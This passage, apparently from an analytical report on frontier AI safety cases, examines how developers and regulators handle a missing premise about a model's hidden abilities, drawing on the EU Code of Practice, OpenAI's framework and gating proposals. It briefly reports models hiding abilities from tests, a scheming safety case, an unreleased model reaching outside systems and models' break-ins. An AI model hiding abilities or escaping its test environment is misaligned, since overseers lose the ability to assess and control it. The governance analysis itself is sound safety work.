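When someone signs for a doubt, they become responsible for it, and a later reviewer knows whom to question. Deciding early how to handle missing premises also helps, because people who have already found a gap may be tempted to choose a standard under which it is acceptable.

But the procedure requires someone to have judged the risk. If nobody knows whether the tests drew out M's full ability, nobody knows whether the risk is tolerable, and the manager who signs is accepting an unknown risk. The procedure works better for a small, well-understood doubt, such as the same group having graded every test. It can also become routine, as with the Nimrod aircraft, which kept flying although its safety case recorded many hazards as "open".

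OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to this rule for harmful manipulation, which includes using models to interfere in elections. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still developing a way to do this for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model. Under this approach, though, OpenAI knowingly releases models before it has a settled way to estimate the risk of manipulation.

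### Weigh the gap against the benefits

The other rules leave out what the public loses when a useful model stays on the shelf. Suppose M would bring $20 million in benefits over six months on the API. If C is false, there is a 10% chance of harm that costs $2 billion. One month of testing would settle whether C is true, and would leave five months of benefits if it is. Let *p* be the probability that C is false. The expected values, in millions of dollars, are:

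| Choice | Formula | *p* = 5% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 200*p* | 10 | 18 |
| Test first | 16.7 × (1 − *p*) | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Never releasing M is the worst choice in both columns. Testing first is best when *p* is 5%, and releasing now is best when *p* is 1%. Testing first and releasing now are equally good when *p* is about 1.8%.

This precision is also the method's weakness, because the developer has to know whether *p* is above or below 1.8%, and P2 is missing precisely because nobody knows how likely M is to have a hidden ability. A developer that wants to release M can choose 1%, and a reviewer couldn't show that the estimate is false. The totals also don't show that the developer and its customers receive the benefits while strangers may suffer the harm.

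Even established standards differ on whether assessing risk includes counting benefits. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes opportunities, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. They give priority to the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI. A developer could follow either standard and call its work risk management.

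Developers may also argue that if they hold a model back, a competitor will release a worse one. This argument can be sound, but only if three further premises are true:

- The competitor will release its model whatever this developer does.
- The competitor's model is more dangerous than M.
- Customers will use M instead of the competitor's model, and not as well as it.

All three premises are necessary, and the developer often has little evidence for any of them. If every developer reasons this way, each one releases its model because the others will, and a gap in a safety case never stops a release. A reviewer can at least ask for the three premises in writing.

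### Software that refuses when a condition fails

Several proposals from 2026 would stop people from trading a failed condition against other advantages. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, is concerned with single actions by an AI system, such as suspending a user's account, but the same rule could govern a release. Under this "Right-to-Act" rule, an action *a* has to meet every required condition K<sub>1</sub> to K<sub>n</sub>:

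Allow *a* if K<sub>i</sub>(*a*) = 1 for every *i*. Otherwise, do not act.

Not acting can mean waiting, passing the matter to a person or asking for more information. In Lavi's example, a platform's software proposes suspending an account because of repeated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, a model's high confidence score and past suspicious activity. But nobody has checked the context, such as whether someone has taken over the user's device or other users have coordinated false reports. A scoring system suspends the account because the combined signals push its score over the threshold, while Lavi's rule sends the case to a person or asks for more information.

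Lavi's proof that no weighted score can replace the rule uses an action that fails one condition but does so well on everything else that its total still passes the threshold. The proof has an unstated assumption that the total can reach the threshold without the failed condition. If each of M's five premises is worth one point and the threshold is five, the score gives the same answers as the strict rule. Lavi would reply that such a score is just a set of hard conditions, which is fair but makes the result largely a matter of definition. The proof does apply to the scores people normally use, such as the committee's average for M earlier.

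M needs only one complete support set, so requiring every premise would be a mistake. Lavi's conditions have only two values, so an unknown premise has to count as a failed one. Doing nothing isn't always safe. If the suspicious account belongs to an attacker, a request for more information leaves the attacker in control of it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable licence that covers one system for one purpose in one jurisdiction. Software first checks that the required evidence is present and unaltered. If something is missing, the application fails or goes to a person. The system then receives a score from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities: risk, alignment with human goals, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. The possible results are approval, conditional approval and denial. An approved system gets a signed certificate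 that has an expiry date and that the issuer can revoke.

The decision rule, as printed, approves a system if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where the letters stand for the five scores in order (C is control here, not the claim about M) and τ is a list of thresholds. The formula does not quite match the text. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. Presumably a high score should mean low risk, but the definition would have to say so. The formula also compares one number with a list. Suppose the thresholds are 90 for control and 50 for auditability, and a system scores 95 and 60. It meets both thresholds, as the text requires, but its lower score of 60 is below 90, so a programmer who followed the formula literally might reject it.

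The proposal accounts for thin evidence by giving each score a confidence interval and, in safety-critical uses, requiring the bottom of the interval to pass too. If M scores 80 for control, with an interval from 60 to 95 and a threshold of 70, it passes the ordinary rule but fails the stricter one. More testing might narrow the interval enough for M to pass.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, borrows from the way institutions control doctors and financial officers, who may reason as they like but need independent evidence before certain acts. An AI agent that wants to put new software into use would go through these steps:

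1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks separate services for that evidence. One reports whether the software passed its tests, another whether two people approved it, and another whether a security scan found serious flaws.
3. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can carry the answers but cannot forge them or reuse them for another request.
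4. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and applies a fixed policy. If anything is missing, it refuses.
5. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log that shows any later tampering.

For M, the build system could sign for P3 and an outside testing team for P2. A missing premise would be obvious because its signature would be missing. But a signature proves only who made a statement, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, so the outside team could still sign a mistaken report.

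The paper's medical example shows how a strict policy can refuse wrongly. The sample rule for prescribing medication requires the patient to be at least 18, so software that enforced it would deny every prescription for a child. Even with a better rule, an adult might have to wait for medication because the service that checks for drug interactions is offline. A real system would need a way for a doctor to override a refusal and a record of who did so and why.

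| Proposal | What the software decides | What people decide | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi | Whether every required condition holds | Which conditions to require | A hypothetical account suspension |
| Saparning | Whether the evidence is complete and the scores pass | The thresholds, the tests and the kinds of evidence | The paper's abstract lists a specification and no trial |
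| Salfeld-Nebgen | Whether the signatures are valid and the policy allows the action | Which actions to control, whom to trust and what the policy should be | A public proof of concept with two worked examples |

Most of the difficult questions about M are in the third column. Software could stop the developer from ignoring a missing P2, but people would first have to put P2 on the list.

### What companies now have to write down

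The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other appropriate means. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 and can include demands for information and model recalls.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with severe risks. A signatory agrees to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, although it also writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. The measures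 on acceptance do not mention weighing benefits, but they set only a minimum for what a company should take into account, which may leave room for it.

The Code deals with uncertain premises by requiring companies to include a safety margin that allows for limitations in their assessment. Its examples closely match M's premises. They include tests that fail to bring out a model's ability (P2), improvements after the assessment (P3) and users who get round the safeguards (P4). A company could treat M as somewhat more capable than its scores suggest and check that the risk would still be acceptable, instead of having to prove that none of these will happen. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so its size is left to judgement.

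Before release, the company must prepare a report that contains:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable;
- the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would no longer hold;
- an account of how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

M's developer could take the second item from its chain, which lists every way its case can fail. A developer with only a folder of test results would have to guess at that item. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still send, without delay, its reasons for proceeding.

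OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI commits to documenting its justification and the conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. DeepMind's scheming case lacked such a threshold.

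OpenAI also says that when it could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, it treated the model as though it had, even without direct evidence. For M, this would mean acting as though M can do the dangerous task whenever P2 is unknown, and relying on the safeguards for C. The missing premise then makes P4 necessary. This seems better than ignoring the gap or refusing outright, provided there is strong evidence that the safeguards work. However, OpenAI does not apply a fixed rule throughout. Its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a strong result in one place might still make up for a gap in another.

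OpenAI has applied a stricter rule to training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. Its own September guidelines on safety documentation would make that kind of pause the normal response to a missing document. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory nationwide and would support state laws until Congress does.

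### Does the person who decides understand the chain?

A complete report doesn't help much if the person who approves the release can't follow it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers write a "personal understanding statement", claiming that they understand four things well enough for the decision at hand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. They should be able to reason through each one, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how it could be revised. For example, an executive who understands M's case should be able to predict that losing P4 matters little if P2 is secure.

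Nobody can master every part of a long case, so the statement may rely on experts, as long as it gives grounds for trusting them. It also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. Here is how an executive might fill it in for M:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What follows |
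|---|---|---|---|
| How the test software stores its logs | Its role only | No, only on the logs being accurate | Record the gap and go on |
| Why fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability | Partial | Yes, because P2 relies on it | Learn more, justify relying on an expert, or don't decide |

The register separates harmless ignorance from ignorance that should stop a decision. The third column is its weak point, because someone who doesn't understand an item may not see that the decision depends on it. For example, an executive who has never heard of hidden abilities could write "no" in the second row. The researchers suggest working through every part of the case with a fixed list of prompts and treating any lingering unease as a reason to look for a flaw. They also propose tests, such as defending the case without help from AI or finding the error in a plausible argument that an AI system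 wrote.

The researchers have devised such tests but not yet tried them. Four people spent twelve weeks playing experts and decision-makers, and writing the statements made them notice gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The researchers leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain of trust is justified.

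### When the decision changes instead

RobotCorp's chief executive originally wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The company required the risk of physical injury to be very low and losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million. DeepMind's scheming case did not help because it covered only Google's internal use and much larger losses.

The researchers narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for the product development team. They then added controls to the system they were assessing, including monitoring of the agent's code and a way to take affected robots out of service. Nobody had built or tested these controls, so the researchers replaced the deployment decision with a decision about whether to pay for building and testing them.

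The same incomplete chain can support funding the controls but not deploying the agent, because the two decisions rely on different claims. Deployment relies on the claim that the controls work, while funding relies on the claim that they probably could work and would be worth the money. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish that the controls would be worth the money, since they never compared the cost with the time the agent would save, or considered the work that would stop whenever a control raised a false alarm. The funding decision therefore also has a missing premise, but a mistake there would waste money and not injure anyone.

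This may be the most useful response to a gap when the developer can wait. One risk is that people will later treat the money already spent as a reason to deploy. The developer could guard against that by deciding in advance which test results would end the project.

### When to check again

The evidence for a premise can go out of date after the decision. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds, which would affect M as follows:

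| Ground for an update | Example for M | Premises in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the company listed has come about | A customer gets past the safeguards | P4 |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change | The developer gives M a web browser | P2, P3 |
| People use the model differently or build it into other systems | A customer connects M to laboratory equipment | P5 |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another company's model helps with an attack | P2, P4 or P5 |
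| New findings undermine the assessment | Researchers find a better way to reveal hidden abilities | P2 |

Including similar models is sensible. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look through its records.

All five depend on somebody noticing, so the Code also sets a timetable. A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The first exception is a little generous, because outsiders can learn new ways to misuse a model that stays the same. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. RobotCorp's imagined case has a similar rule: if the company moved from Gemini 2.5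 to a newer version, the agent would lose its permission to add code until the company had checked the case again.

Someone also has to decide what happens between the trigger and the new assessment. Suppose the developer replaces M's filter as an emergency repair in the third month, and P4 becomes unknown. The Code requires the company to act if the risks are no longer acceptable, but an update that finds them still acceptable is due only within a "reasonable amount of time". M could therefore stay on the API while the developer tests the new filter. Under Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, evidence has an expiry time, after which the hub refuses any new request that relies on it. If the developer has established P2, C still follows from the tests, and taking M offline would interrupt service needlessly. If P2 is also unknown, M would be running without a complete argument for its safety, and the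 expiry rule would be the better default. The developer can find out in advance which situation it would be in by checking whether a complete support set remains after each premise is removed.
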